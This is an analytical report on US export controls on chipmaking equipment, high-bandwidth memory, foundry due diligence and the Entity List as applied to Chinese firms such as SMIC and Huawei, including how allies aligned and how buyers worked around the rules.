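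The phone revealed a problem with BIS's practice of classifying fabs by their output, which can change after equipment is delivered. A DUV machine that prints 28-nanometre chips in one exposure per layer can print 7-nanometre chips in several. When BIS put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, it applied a presumption of denial only to equipment "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres or below. Hardly any machine except an EUV scanner fits that description, so SMIC could lawfully buy most of what it needed.

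Making the chip may still have been illegal. Under a 2020 version of the foreign direct product rule, a chipmaker using American equipment needs a license to produce chips for Huawei, even outside the United States. In March 2024 Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, told a congressional committee that SMIC had "potentially" broken US law.

### Buying ahead of the next rule

Chinese fabs bought equipment in record amounts while they still could. SEMI, the industry's trade association, put equipment sales in China at $28.3 billion in 2022, $36.6 billion in 2023 and $49.6 billion in 2024, when China accounted for 42 percent of the world total. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 46 percent in the third quarter of 2023 and 49 percent in the first quarter of 2024.

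Not all of this was stockpiling. Chinese companies were building many fabs for older chips, and ASML said it was filling Chinese orders from earlier years while customers elsewhere postponed theirs. The timing of some deliveries is harder to explain that way. ASML had Dutch licenses to ship certain newly controlled machines only until the end of 2023, and that December China imported about $1.1 billion of Dutch lithography equipment, roughly ten times as much as a year earlier.

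Chipmaking equipment is more useful to stockpile than chips. An AI processor is outdated within a few years, but a well-maintained lithography machine can print wafers for decades, and a fab can switch it to new products. A later ban on sales does not affect machines already installed, so a government can then restrict only spare parts, software and servicing, as several later additions to the US controls did.

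### October 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) came out seven weeks after the Mate 60 Pro. It abolished 3B090, moved most of its entries to an older list and added many more, covering additional deposition machines and equipment for etching, annealing, cleaning and use with EUV lithography. BIS had removed dry etching equipment from the list in 2015 because countries outside the international control system were selling it. The 2023 rule restored controls on more precise types, which BIS found only in countries within that system. It also extended the license requirement to buyers in all the arms-embargoed countries, not just China and Macau.

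Some of the new wording was narrower. A commenter complained that a control on any machine "capable of" one kind of tungsten deposition covered old technology, because fabs had used the process for more than two decades, including for 90-nanometre chips. BIS replaced "capable of" in many entries with "designed for" or similar words and made the wording on tungsten more specific.

The list included DUV lithography machines for the first time. One group had an overlay error of 1.50 nanometres or less, and the other had an error of more than 1.50 but no more than 2.4 nanometres. The second group contained ASML's NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, older machines that are still accurate enough for multi-patterning. The Dutch government had published the 1.50 figure in June, so the Mate 60 Pro can't have been the reason for that part of the rule.

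ASML builds these machines in the Netherlands, and American parts make up less than a quarter of their value, so the de minimis rule would normally have kept them outside US jurisdiction. BIS reduced the threshold to zero for the second group if the machine was meant for making advanced-node chips, but made an exception for machines shipped from a country that controlled them itself, so the Dutch government could regain authority over ASML's exports by adopting the American limit. After it did so in September 2024, ASML applied to the Dutch government instead of the US government for licenses to sell the two models.

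Some companies had interpreted "fabrication facility" in the end-use control to mean only the production floor, which left out nearby engineering work. BIS removed the word "fabrication" and explained that a facility was a building. The control then covered everything in the same building as an advanced production line, but not work in other buildings.

### December 2024

Thirteen months later, BIS issued its largest set of equipment controls. Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) reports that they cover 24 types of equipment and three types of software tools. Many of the additions are highly technical, but BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) shows that the agency focused on what a fab needs to extend the capabilities of its DUV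 machines.

The December 2024 rule controlled instruments that measure overlay and wafer shape because these help with multi-patterning, which the rule described as a way for "legacy photolithography machines" to make advanced chips. It also controlled software for designing chips with multi-patterning, software that adjusts a mask to compensate for distortions in printing, and software and know-how for making a DUV machine more productive. According to the law firm Covington, the control on know-how applies when it increases the number of wafers the machine processes per hour by more than 1 percent. Other entries covered nanoimprint lithography, which stamps a pattern onto the wafer instead of projecting it, and machines that etch the vertical connections in stacked memory.

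Most of these tools also have uses in making older chips. BIS therefore divided the equipment into tiers:

| Code | Equipment | License requirement in China |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced parts of 3B001 and 3B002 | Used only or designed specifically for advanced-node chips | Every buyer |
| 3B993 | Enables advanced-node production but also has established uses in older processes | Fabs making advanced-node chips and restricted companies |
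| 3B994 | Supports advanced-node production but also has uses in older processes | Fabs making advanced-node chips and restricted companies |

BIS moved seven of the kinds of equipment in 3B993 there from the stricter 3B001, including some etching and cleaning machines and the less accurate DUV machines. A Chinese fab that made only older chips and was not on the Entity List could now buy these from American suppliers without a license. The largest expansion of the equipment controls also relaxed some of the previous year's controls, though this again depended on sellers knowing what the fab produced.

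BIS also corrected several definitions. It removed the air pressure between processing steps from two entries because that pressure varied between systems and had little bearing on the machine's capability. It deleted another entry from 2023 after concluding that its parameters "do not control the targeted" equipment, which other entries did control. Both errors resemble the one BIS had made with the transfer rate for chips.

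In 2022 BIS began requiring licenses for items that would help Chinese companies build their own chipmaking equipment. In 2023, as a concession to industry, it narrowed this control to equipment for the "front end", where fabs form the circuits on the wafer, and left out equipment for assembly and testing. It restored the broader control in December 2024 because companies had found the distinction hard to apply, and a part bought for an assembly machine could end up in an etching machine.

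#### The DRAM limit

BIS had defined advanced DRAM by its half-pitch, which is half the distance between neighbouring lines in the memory array. The Bureau of Industry and Security found that fabs could fit more memory into the same area without reducing the half-pitch, by using a more compact cell or stacking chips vertically. High-bandwidth memory, which depends on stacking, could also escape the definition. BIS replaced the old limit with two new ones, and a chip counts as advanced if it meets either:

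- a memory cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres
- a memory density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre

The first figure restates the old half-pitch limit of 18 nanometres as a cell area. In the usual layout, a DRAM cell takes up six times the square of the half-pitch, which at 18 nanometres is 1,944 square nanometres, or 0.0019 square micrometres. A more compact layout takes up only four times the square, so a chip with a half-pitch of 20 nanometres would have a cell of 0.0016 square micrometres and be covered by the new definition but not the old one. For stacked memory, BIS divides the capacity of the whole stack by the area the stack occupies.

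BIS said it intended only to prevent "possible future workarounds", not to change the current effect of the controls. This was one of the few times it closed a gap before anyone was known to have used it. Six weeks later it revised the definition again, in a rule that dealt mainly with contract chipmakers (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). This revision raised the cell limit to 0.0026 square micrometres, or a half-pitch of about 21 nanometres in the usual layout, and did extend the controls to fabs they had not previously covered.

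#### The wafer bridge

In October 2024 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that a bridge connected two neighbouring SMIC fabs, one advanced and the other supposedly not. SMIC could move wafers across it during production, so it could order a machine for the second building, where the end-use control did not apply, and use it on wafers from the first. Since BIS had defined a facility as a building, a seller could argue that such a sale was legal.

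BIS responded in December with Red Flag 27, which left the definition of a facility unchanged. If the buyer's building is physically connected to one that makes advanced-node chips, and wafers can move between them during production, the seller must assume that both make such chips. To proceed without a license, the seller has to show that the buyer's building does not, and BIS tells it to request an advisory opinion.

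Two other red flags apply when a fab that makes older chips orders equipment designed for advanced ones, and when a customer requests service for a machine that was altered after delivery for more advanced work. These red flags only help if the seller can see what is happening at the plant. BIS noted in 2023 that equipment makers typically keep staff on site at their customers' fabs, so they are more likely than chip sellers to notice such problems.

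### How one chip can bring a foreign machine under US law

In late 2024 a Chinese fab could still buy machines that American companies made in Southeast Asia, or that foreign competitors made without much American content. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reported that Chinese companies of concern had kept buying such equipment, and that the equipment still depended on American technology or on chips made with that technology. BIS therefore wrote two new foreign direct product rules. One applies to the most advanced equipment going to any buyer in China or another arms-embargoed country. The other, called the Footnote 5 rule, applies to a much wider range of equipment but only to certain companies, which are marked with that footnote on the Entity List. Covington counts 16 of them, including several SMIC affiliates.

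Take a cleaning machine that a South Korean company designs and builds in South Korea, with no American parts. To find out whether it needs a US license, the company goes through four steps:

1. It checks whether the machine matches one of the equipment codes in the rule.
2. It checks where the machine is going. The first rule applies if the company knows, or has reason to know, that the destination is China or another arms-embargoed country. The Footnote 5 rule applies if one of the marked companies is a party to the transaction or is buying or producing equipment that will contain the item.
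3. It looks for a link to American technology. There is one if American technology or software went directly into the machine, or if a plant that relies on American equipment produced it. There is also one if the machine merely contains something that such a plant produced.
4. It checks whether the country it is shipping from, or in some cases the home country of its parent company, is exempt.

The last part of step 3 is new. Earlier rules depended on how a company had made the product itself. Now a controller chip inside the machine is enough, even if a Korean company designed the chip and a Taiwanese one made it, as long as the chip was made with American equipment. BIS concluded from supply chain data that nearly every fab uses such equipment. Under Red Flag 26, sellers should therefore presume that a machine meets the test if it contains at least one chip. Allen and Goldston conclude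 that the rule treats "effectively all chips on earth" as American. BIS also set the de minimis threshold to zero for machines that contain a chip actually made in the United States.

Modern chipmaking machines can't work without chips, so step 3 excludes almost nothing, and most cases depend on the exemptions in step 4. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* lists 33 exempt countries, including Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel are not on the list. For the most advanced equipment, a country can also become exempt by adopting equivalent controls.

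The following table shows whether a seller would need a US license under the two rules:

| Seller and place of shipment | Most advanced equipment, any Chinese buyer | 3B993 equipment, Footnote 5 company | Most other chipmaking equipment, Footnote 5 company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese company, from Japan | No | No | No |
| South Korean company, from South Korea | Yes, unless South Korea adopts equivalent controls | Yes, unless South Korea adopts equivalent controls | No |
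| Japanese company, from Malaysia | Yes | Yes | No |
| American company, from Malaysia | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The rules are strictest for American companies' own factories abroad. They don't restrict a machine that a Japanese company ships from Japan, even if the Japanese government doesn't control its export. BIS justified the exemption by saying that the 33 governments belong to international control systems and have the authority to restrict the most important equipment, but it did not require them to have used that authority.

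### What the Netherlands and Japan control

The United States needed Dutch and Japanese cooperation from the start. The Dutch company ASML has only two serious competitors in lithography, both Japanese, and Japanese companies also compete with American ones in deposition, etching and cleaning. Allen and Goldston quote an American official who conceded after the October 2022 rule that unilateral controls "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us".

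The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reportedly reached an agreement in January 2023. Japan carried out its part through a license requirement for advanced chipmaking equipment, which its trade ministry published on 31 March (Nakagawa, Matsumoto and Zhang). The requirement covered 23 types of equipment and took effect in July. The Dutch requirement, which included the more accurate DUV machines, took effect in September. Neither country's rule named China. In April 2025 the Netherlands added some measuring and inspection equipment, four months after BIS had done the same.

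These controls left several gaps. Chinese fabs had nine months after the American rule to buy Japanese equipment and almost eleven to buy Dutch machines. Japan and the Netherlands also mainly control listed goods. Allen and Goldston find that American allies often have no equivalent of the Entity List or the foreign direct product rule. A supplier in such a country may be free to sell an unlisted machine to a fab that an American competitor cannot serve at all.

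International agreements are of little help because most allies' export control systems rely on lists that every member of a multilateral group must approve, and the main group for dual-use goods, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia. BIS said in 2023 that it was controlling the new equipment "in anticipation of" Wassenaar's approval. But Allen and Goldston find that allies can generally impose at least some controls of their own on advanced chips and equipment. They conclude that governments need the capacity to enforce controls and the willingness to adopt them, as well as the legal authority.

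### Alignment or reach

The case for waiting for allies is that acting alone drives business away from American suppliers. After the 2022 rule, many companies told BIS that foreign manufacturers were starting to "design out" American parts to avoid coming under US law. Zero de minimis strengthens this incentive, since a single American part can make a manufacturer lose its Chinese sales. In October 2023, BIS tried to limit the damage by promising to presume approval when a foreign machine outside US control could do the same job. That protected American sales, but it also let a foreign supplier set the limit on what China could buy.

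The one-chip rule makes it nearly impossible for companies in countries without an exemption to design American technology out of their products, because almost no chips outside China are made without American equipment. The rule also gives foreign governments less reason to cooperate in enforcement when their companies need permission from Washington to sell their own products. American officials depend on that cooperation when a factory in Asia ships to a customer in China.

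So far the two methods have worked together more than the debate suggests. The United States acted first in October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024, and the Netherlands followed within a year each time. In 2024, the exception in the zero de minimis rule gave the Netherlands a direct incentive to follow. The Dutch government presented its decisions as based on its own security assessments, and it may have adopted some of the controls anyway. Still, the sequence fits the view that American pressure produced alignment, after a delay in which Chinese fabs could keep buying equipment. It fits less well the idea that allies would have moved as quickly if Washington had simply asked.

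In 2026 members of Congress from both parties tried to shorten that delay with the MATCH Act. The bill would target all immersion DUV machines, which have water between lens and wafer, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026). It would also restrict support for machines already in China and give allies 150 days to align their controls. Chinese fabs' access to these machines would no longer depend on overlay, so the bill would also affect fabs that make only older chips. The restrictions on support would be the first serious attempt to reduce the value of the machines that China bought in 2023 and 2024. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.

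The Dutch government has objected strongly to the bill. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), published by People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet with an interest in the dispute, quotes Prime Minister Rob Jetten calling it "extremely unwise". Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing on 25 November that the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls, and the EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, raised serious concerns five days later. Congress had not passed the bill by early December, and IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that it may have to wait until 2027.

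## High-bandwidth memory and chips made by contract manufacturers

Controls on chipmaking machines limit what Chinese factories can produce, but a Chinese company that designs its own AI processor can still buy parts for it abroad. Huawei's Ascend series is the main example. An Ascend 910B combines a large logic die, which does the calculating, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply it with data. The later 910C joins two such dies. Designs like these, and their foreign parts, became more important once Nvidia could no longer sell its best processors in China. The memory came from South Korea, and many of the logic dies turned out to come from Taiwan.

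### Why AI processors need stacked memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked DRAM chips joined by thousands of tiny vertical wires. Each stack sits so close to the processor that 1,024 data lines can run between the two, compared with 32 for an ordinary graphics memory chip.

bandwidth in gigabytes per second = data lines × gigabits per second on each line ÷ 8

A stack of HBM2e, the third generation of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), delivers 461 gigabytes per second at 3.6 gigabits per second per line. A fast graphics memory chip delivers 80 gigabytes per second at 20 gigabits per second per line. Huawei's 910C processor has a memory bandwidth of about 3,200 gigabytes per second, so Huawei would need about 40 graphics memory chips to replace the processor's HBM, more than there is room for around it.

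CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* argues that no company spending billions on a data center can accept processors that sit idle 90 percent of the time, waiting for data. It cites an estimate by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) makes up roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate the HBM market.

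HBM was an obvious chokepoint because it had so few suppliers, but the 2022 and 2023 controls barely restricted it, most likely because BIS was focused on finished processors. An A100 comes with its HBM already attached, so banning the A100 also kept that memory out of China. But Chinese designers could still import bare stacks and attach them to their own processors, and CSIS reports that Chinese firms acquired "massive volumes" of HBM.

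CSIS names Samsung as Huawei's main supplier of high-bandwidth memory, although the 2020 rule that stopped contract chipmakers from supplying Huawei applied to foreign goods made with American equipment, which should have included Korean memory. The memory presumably reached Huawei through other companies, which could buy it without a license.

### The control of December 2024

In BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024), the agency extended its earlier concerns about weapons and surveillance to HBM, because advanced AI models and supercomputers depend on it. The new entry, ECCN 3A090.c, uses this measure:

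memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area of the package or stack in square millimetres

According to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*, a memory stack with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter needs a license to be sent to China, Macau or the other arms-embargoed countries, or to any company that is headquartered or has a parent there, wherever it operates. Huawei therefore can't avoid the control by buying through a subsidiary in Vietnam. The rule covers Samsung and SK Hynix because they use American machines.

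CSIS gives the threshold as 3.3 instead of 2. The difference comes from a new license exception, which sellers can use for stacks with a density below 3.3. Applying the formula to typical bandwidths and approximate package sizes shows where the generations fall:

| Generation | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | Area (mm²) | Density | Shipment to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 256 | 92 | 2.8 | Possible under the exception |
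| HBM2e | 461 | 110 | 4.2 | License, with a presumption of denial |
| HBM3 | 819 | 121 | 6.8 | License, with a presumption of denial |

Officials confirmed to CSIS that they meant to leave HBM2, which dates from 2016, available under strict checks.

A manufacturer could try to repeat what Nvidia did with the H800 by slowing an HBM2e stack by a little over a fifth, which would bring its density below 3.3. This is much less useful than it was for processors, because the exception also limits who can buy the memory and how it is sold. The seller must have its headquarters in the United States or a close partner country and no parent in an arms-embargoed one. The company that designs the finished chip must buy the memory directly. The seller must ship it straight to the packaging site, which must confirm in writing that it packaged the stacks and sent them to that designer. According to CSIS,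 the buyer also may not use the memory for AI or put it in AI chips.

### Buying before the ban

Chinese companies had months of warning about the HBM control. By the end of July 2024, news outlets were reporting that Washington was considering restricting HBM. In August, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Huawei, Baidu and others were stockpiling Samsung's HBM, and that China had accounted for about 30 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of the year. BIS's rule took effect on 2 December, but sellers did not have to comply with the HBM control until 31 December, which gave buyers another four weeks. This delay is hard to reconcile with BIS's argument that it skips advance notice partly to prevent stockpiling.

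SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that Huawei had accumulated 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory from Samsung, enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910C processors at eight stacks each. The true stock could be considerably smaller or larger.

SemiAnalysis also described a way for Chinese buyers to keep getting HBM. The control does not cover HBM already packaged with a processor, as long as processing is the package's main function. Sellers could attach HBM2e to a cheap logic die with weak solder and ship the package to China, where the buyer would remove the memory. The exemption makes sense because 3A090 already limits processors separately, but those limits depend on computing power, so restricted memory could enter China attached to a processor too weak to be restricted.

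### The TSMC dies in Huawei's processor

In October 2024 TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B processor and found a logic die made by TSMC. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020. Reuters then reported that TSMC had stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the bitcoin-mining company Bitmain, after finding that a chip Sophgo had ordered matched the one in the 910B. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

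Estimates of the number of dies differ. Gregory Allen of CSIS wrote in March 2025 that government officials had told the center there were more than 2 million. Lennart Heim of the research organization RAND put the number at nearly 3 million, and SemiAnalysis at 2.9 million. At four stacks of memory per die, 2.9 million dies would need 11.6 million stacks, close to the 13 million that SemiAnalysis believes Huawei had bought. SemiAnalysis's two estimates are therefore roughly consistent, though they are not independent.

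One breach at a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, may have supplied more computing power than the H20, the legal chip that Washington debated for months. A 910C performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 390 trillion per die, for a TPP of 6,240 per die. If all the dies from the breach had ended up in working 910Cs, their combined computing power would be about four to six times that of the 1.3 million H20s that Chinese companies had ordered by April 2025. The real ratio is lower because some dies went into the slower 910B and packaging ruined others.

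Red Flag 19, which BIS introduced in October 2023, was supposed to help TSMC notice orders like this. It applied to products with both HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, but a bare die has no HBM because a packager adds it later. The transistor threshold was also too high. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of 15,832, so a chip with the same ratio and 50 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 9,900, about twice the limit of 4,800.

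BIS conceded in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that chips below the transistor count in the red flag could exceed the performance limits. It also described how a customer could order dies just below that count and hire another company to combine them into something more powerful. Foundries could not always check a chip's performance, because some contracts forbid them to analyse a customer's design file, and the file does not reliably show how fast the finished chip will be. BIS had been relying on foundries to question their customers' statements but had given them little to check those statements against.

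### The foundry due diligence rule

Reuters reported that in November 2024 the US government ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI chips made at 7 nanometres or below to Chinese customers. The January 2025 rule replaced this emergency measure with a general presumption. Foundries and packaging companies must presume that any logic chip they ship falls under 3A090.a and is meant for a data center if it is made with a 16/14-nanometre process or below, or with non-planar transistors. Unless they can overcome that presumption, they must follow the license requirements for restricted AI processors. Companies further along the supply chain, such as phone makers exporting their phones, do not have to make the presumption.

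A foundry can overcome the presumption that a chip is restricted if the chip's designer is approved or authorized. BIS began with a list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Qualcomm. It also created a temporary category of "authorized" designers for companies that have headquarters in Taiwan or certain partner countries and no parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. For authorized designers, the foundry must file quarterly reports to BIS on the restricted or presumptively restricted chips it has sold them. It must also submit a questionnaire covering warning signs such as a freight company listed as the final destination or apparent overpayment.

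The foundry can instead rely on an attestation by the chip's packager that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The packager must be either the foundry itself, working outside the arms-embargoed countries and Macau, or one of 24 approved companies. For products without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. BIS's explanation gives no figure for 2028.

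The packager estimates the number of transistors by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors that the manufacturing process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding up the results. TSMC's first 7-nanometre process can fit about 91 million, so a single die reaches 30 billion at 330 square millimetres, however densely its designer has filled it. Nvidia's A100, made with a related process, would count as 75 billion although it has 54 billion. The method overstates the transistor count of most chips, but a foundry can apply it without seeing the design.

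### An order from Singapore

Suppose that in March 2025 a small company in Singapore asks TSMC to make a chip with a 200-square-millimetre die for inspecting goods on a production line. TSMC would use its 7-nanometre process, so the presumption applies even though the chip is not designed for data centers.

TSMC first checks the designer. The company is not on the approved list, and Singapore is not one of the places whose designers count as authorized. The chip can still qualify through its packaging. The die counts as 200 × 91 million, or 18.2 billion transistors. If TSMC packages the chip in Taiwan, it can attest to that number and ship the chip without treating it as a restricted AI processor. An approved packager in Malaysia could do the same. If the customer wants TSMC to send unpackaged dies to a cheaper company that is not on the list, the chip is still presumed to be a restricted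 AI processor.

The rule blocks the route that Huawei apparently used. A front company can still lie about the purpose of its chip, but it can't collect bare dies from the foundry and have an unknown packager add the high-bandwidth memory.

If the Singaporean company later puts two of the dies into one package, the count rises to 36.4 billion, which is over the limit in both 2025 and 2027. The product would qualify from 2029, provided that it contains no HBM. The company would have to wait four years or find another way to qualify, even though its chip was never meant for AI training.

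### What BIS closed in November 2026

The packaging route had a weakness because it applied regardless of who owned the chip's designer. A chip that counts as just under 30 billion transistors can still be a serious AI processor. In a process like the H100's, with roughly 140 million transistors per square millimetre, that count corresponds to a die of about 214 square millimetres. With the H100's performance density, the chip would have a TPP of about 4,200, which is below 4,800, but its performance density would still bring it under 3A090.a. A front company could order many such chips and connect them.

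이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, says the November 2026 rule targets Chinese investors who set up companies in Southeast Asia, divide a design to stay below the transistor limit, and order the chips from Korean or Taiwanese foundries. Foundries can no longer use either packaging route if the designer or its ultimate parent's headquarters is in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now requires licenses for advanced AI chips in general for the same places. BIS argued that the change gives the government oversight of companies in certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere.

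The imagined company in Singapore would now have to join the approved list or have its order licensed as if it were for AI processors, even if its chip were a single small die packaged by TSMC. To join the list, it would apply to a committee of several US departments, which considers an applicant's ownership, compliance record and ability to prevent diversion. One passage of the January 2025 rule describes applicants as designers that plan to produce chips covered by 3A090.a, which is odd because this company would be trying to show that its chips are not covered. The formal criteria require only that an applicant has designed chips or has credible plans to do so.

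The January 2025 rule barred companies with headquarters or a parent in China from both the approved list and authorized status. If those conditions still apply, a Chinese designer cannot overcome the presumption for any logic chip made abroad at 16/14 nanometres or below. That would include phone and car chips, which the controls had mostly not restricted since 2022. The rule, which was aimed at disguised AI chips, would then require a license for most of the advanced chips that Chinese companies order from foreign foundries.

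### One presumption, many designers

The best argument for the presumption is that BIS doesn't have to predict how customers will next try to evade the controls. A customer that falsifies a data sheet, uses a front company or splits a design into smaller dies still needs a foundry, and BIS notes that only a few foundries can make chips this advanced. Those foundries can also check for themselves the facts that the presumption relies on. Under the performance thresholds of 2022 and 2023, they had to rely on performance figures from their customers.

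The rule's drawback is that it treats many ordinary chips as suspect. A 16-nanometre process fits about 29 million transistors into a square millimetre, so even a die of the maximum size, 860 square millimetres, counts as about 25 billion. No single-die chip made with that process can reach the limit, but a designer without approved or authorized status still needs a trusted packager to confirm that its chip is below it.

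The American industry's trade association, SIA (2025), asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors. The calculation above supports the request, since a chip with 10 billion transistors and the H100's performance density would have a TPP of about 1,400, below the floor of 1,600. Buyers could still combine many such chips, but SIA offered to limit the exemption to chips without HBM or an equivalent, such as fast connections between dies, so it would weaken the controls very little.

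SIA also asked for an exemption for prototype wafers shared by several customers, each of which gets a few hundred dies to test its designs. It proposed a cap of 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per customer on each run. Huawei needed millions of dies, so this concession looks safe too. Another complaint was that a foundry needs an approved packager's attestation about the finished chip before it can send the wafers, when the packager can attest only to the planned chip.

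Most of the burden falls on small companies. According to 이, mainly small designers without approved status used the packaging routes. Closing those routes also affects the firms that served these designers. Six of the 24 approved packagers are Korean, including Samsung, which also runs a foundry. BIS argued in 2025 that authorized status would let most designers proceed without a license, since the eligible places provide the vast majority of foundries' revenue. But revenue share is a poor measure of the effect on small companies, and authorized status was temporary. BIS (2026) moved the deadline from April to 31 December 2026. After that, a designer in Taiwan or a partner country keeps the status for only 180 days, and only if it has applied for approval.

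## Listed companies and their subsidiaries

The foundry rule of January 2025 uses a list of companies that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) trusts and treats most other chip designers as suspect. The Entity List instead names organizations that BIS distrusts, and for years sellers could treat almost any other buyer as an ordinary customer. Exporters could check a buyer simply by searching for its name, but a buyer could get around the list by using a different name.

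### What a listing covers

To list an organization, BIS needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the organization acts against US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of doing so. Each entry specifies which items need a license and how BIS will review applications. For most of the chip companies, the license requirement covers every item subject to the EAR, including ordinary office equipment, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial.

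The committee that decides on listings can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one or change its entry (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). A single department can therefore keep a company on the list even if all the others want it removed. This makes a listing harder to undo than to make, whereas BIS can withdraw a rule as quickly as it can issue one.

Until September 2025, an entry covered the named organization and any branch in the same country that was not a separate legal entity. A separately incorporated subsidiary was "legally distinct", so the restrictions did not apply to it unless BIS listed it too. In the Federal Register (2025), BIS gives the example of a listed Chinese company with a sales office in Malaysia. A seller could supply the office without a license unless BIS had also listed the office or the seller had information that the goods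 were meant for the Chinese company.

BIS listed SMIC and ten of its subsidiaries in December 2020, and added two more subsidiaries in 2024. The Wire China, a news outlet that covers Chinese business, found in July 2025 that several of SMIC's largest subsidiaries were still not on the list. Two of them, with combined registered capital of $10.5 billion, were founded after the 2020 listing. SMIC had set up a third, with $5 billion, just days before it. This was not necessarily an attempt to evade the listing, since chipmakers often create a new company for each fab so that local governments can invest in it. The end-use control had covered these companies since 2022 if they made advanced chips, so their absence from the list mattered most for those that said they made older ones.

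Huawei is a more extreme case. BIS has listed more than 140 of its subsidiaries since 2019, yet The Wire China reported that another 131 majority-owned ones were still unlisted in the summer of 2025. (The outlet's July article gives almost the same number for Huawei and SMIC combined, so the count is rough.)

The people who ran a listed company can also start a new one with no formal tie to it. BIS listed the supercomputer maker Sugon in June 2019. According to the New York Times, former Sugon executives founded a server company, Nettrix, within about half a year, and it soon partnered with Nvidia. BIS listed Nettrix in March 2025.

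### What the footnotes add

By itself, a listing covers only goods already subject to the EAR. A chip made in Taiwan with little American content normally isn't, so a foundry there could still supply a listed company. Certain footnotes to the list close that gap by applying a foreign direct product rule to the entries they mark.

Footnote 1 applies to Huawei and its designated affiliates, and Footnote 3 applies similarly to Russian and Belarusian military buyers. Footnote 4, created in October 2022, also works similarly to Footnote 1, according to EMSNow's *Pillsbury Law Group Analysis of Recent U.S. Commerce China-Related Export Controls*. BIS first applied it to 28 Chinese organizations already on the list. Footnote 5 is the December 2024 rule on foreign chipmaking equipment.

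For a chip designer without a factory, footnote 4 can do more damage than the listing itself. TSMC made the chips for Biren, a Shanghai designer of AI processors. After the October 2022 rule, the Financial Times reported that Biren was slowing its most advanced processor to stay within the limits, much as Nvidia did with the A800. In October 2023 BIS listed Biren and another designer, Moore Threads, with footnote 4. Foundries that use American equipment then needed a license to make chips for either company, however slow the chips were. The new performance thresholds released the same day already covered Biren's processor, so the listings mattered mainly for the two companies' later designs.

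Biren and Moore Thread take up 13 entries because BIS had to name each subsidiary. Three of the names, including Superburning Semiconductor (Nanjing), contain neither company's name, so an exporter searching for the parent companies could have missed them.

### How the list grew

These were the main actions affecting chips and computing:

| Date | Action |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Footnote 4 for 28 existing Chinese entries |
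| October 2023 | 13 additions for Biren, Moore Threads and their subsidiaries, all with footnote 4 |
| December 2024 | 140 additions and 14 changed entries; footnote 5 for nine of the new entries and seven older ones |
| January 2025 | More than two dozen additions, including Sophgo, whose order at TSMC matched a Huawei die |
| March 2025 | 80 additions, 12 of them for work on AI and supercomputers |
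| September 2025 | 32 additions, including two companies that had bought equipment for SMIC |

The number of names each action added is not a good measure of its severity. The first action added none but cut 28 organizations off from many foreign suppliers, while some of the 140 additions of December 2024 were small firms. Friedman and O'Casey (2024) report in *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* that the December 2024 additions were in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore.

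BIS also tightened SMIC's entry that month. Until then, the company could buy most of the equipment it needed. The presumption of denial now covers all items except those for making 200-millimetre wafers, an older and smaller size, in a plant built for them. For some other listed fabs, BIS created a license exception that allows older equipment under strict conditions. The supplier must notify BIS 45 days before shipping, according to Morgan Lewis, and report every year that the fab is not using the equipment for advanced chips.

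SwaySure, a memory-chip company in Shenzhen, was one of the December additions. In 2023, Bloomberg reported that the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, had warned that Huawei was building a network of fabs under other companies' names. Such fabs could order American equipment that Huawei could not. SwaySure's known backer is the Shenzhen city government, so even a complete list of Huawei's subsidiaries would have left it out.

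BIS listed Inspur Group, one of the world's largest server makers, in March 2023, but left out the Inspur-named subsidiaries that build the servers, so American suppliers could keep selling to them. In March 2025 it listed six of these subsidiaries, including one in Taiwan.

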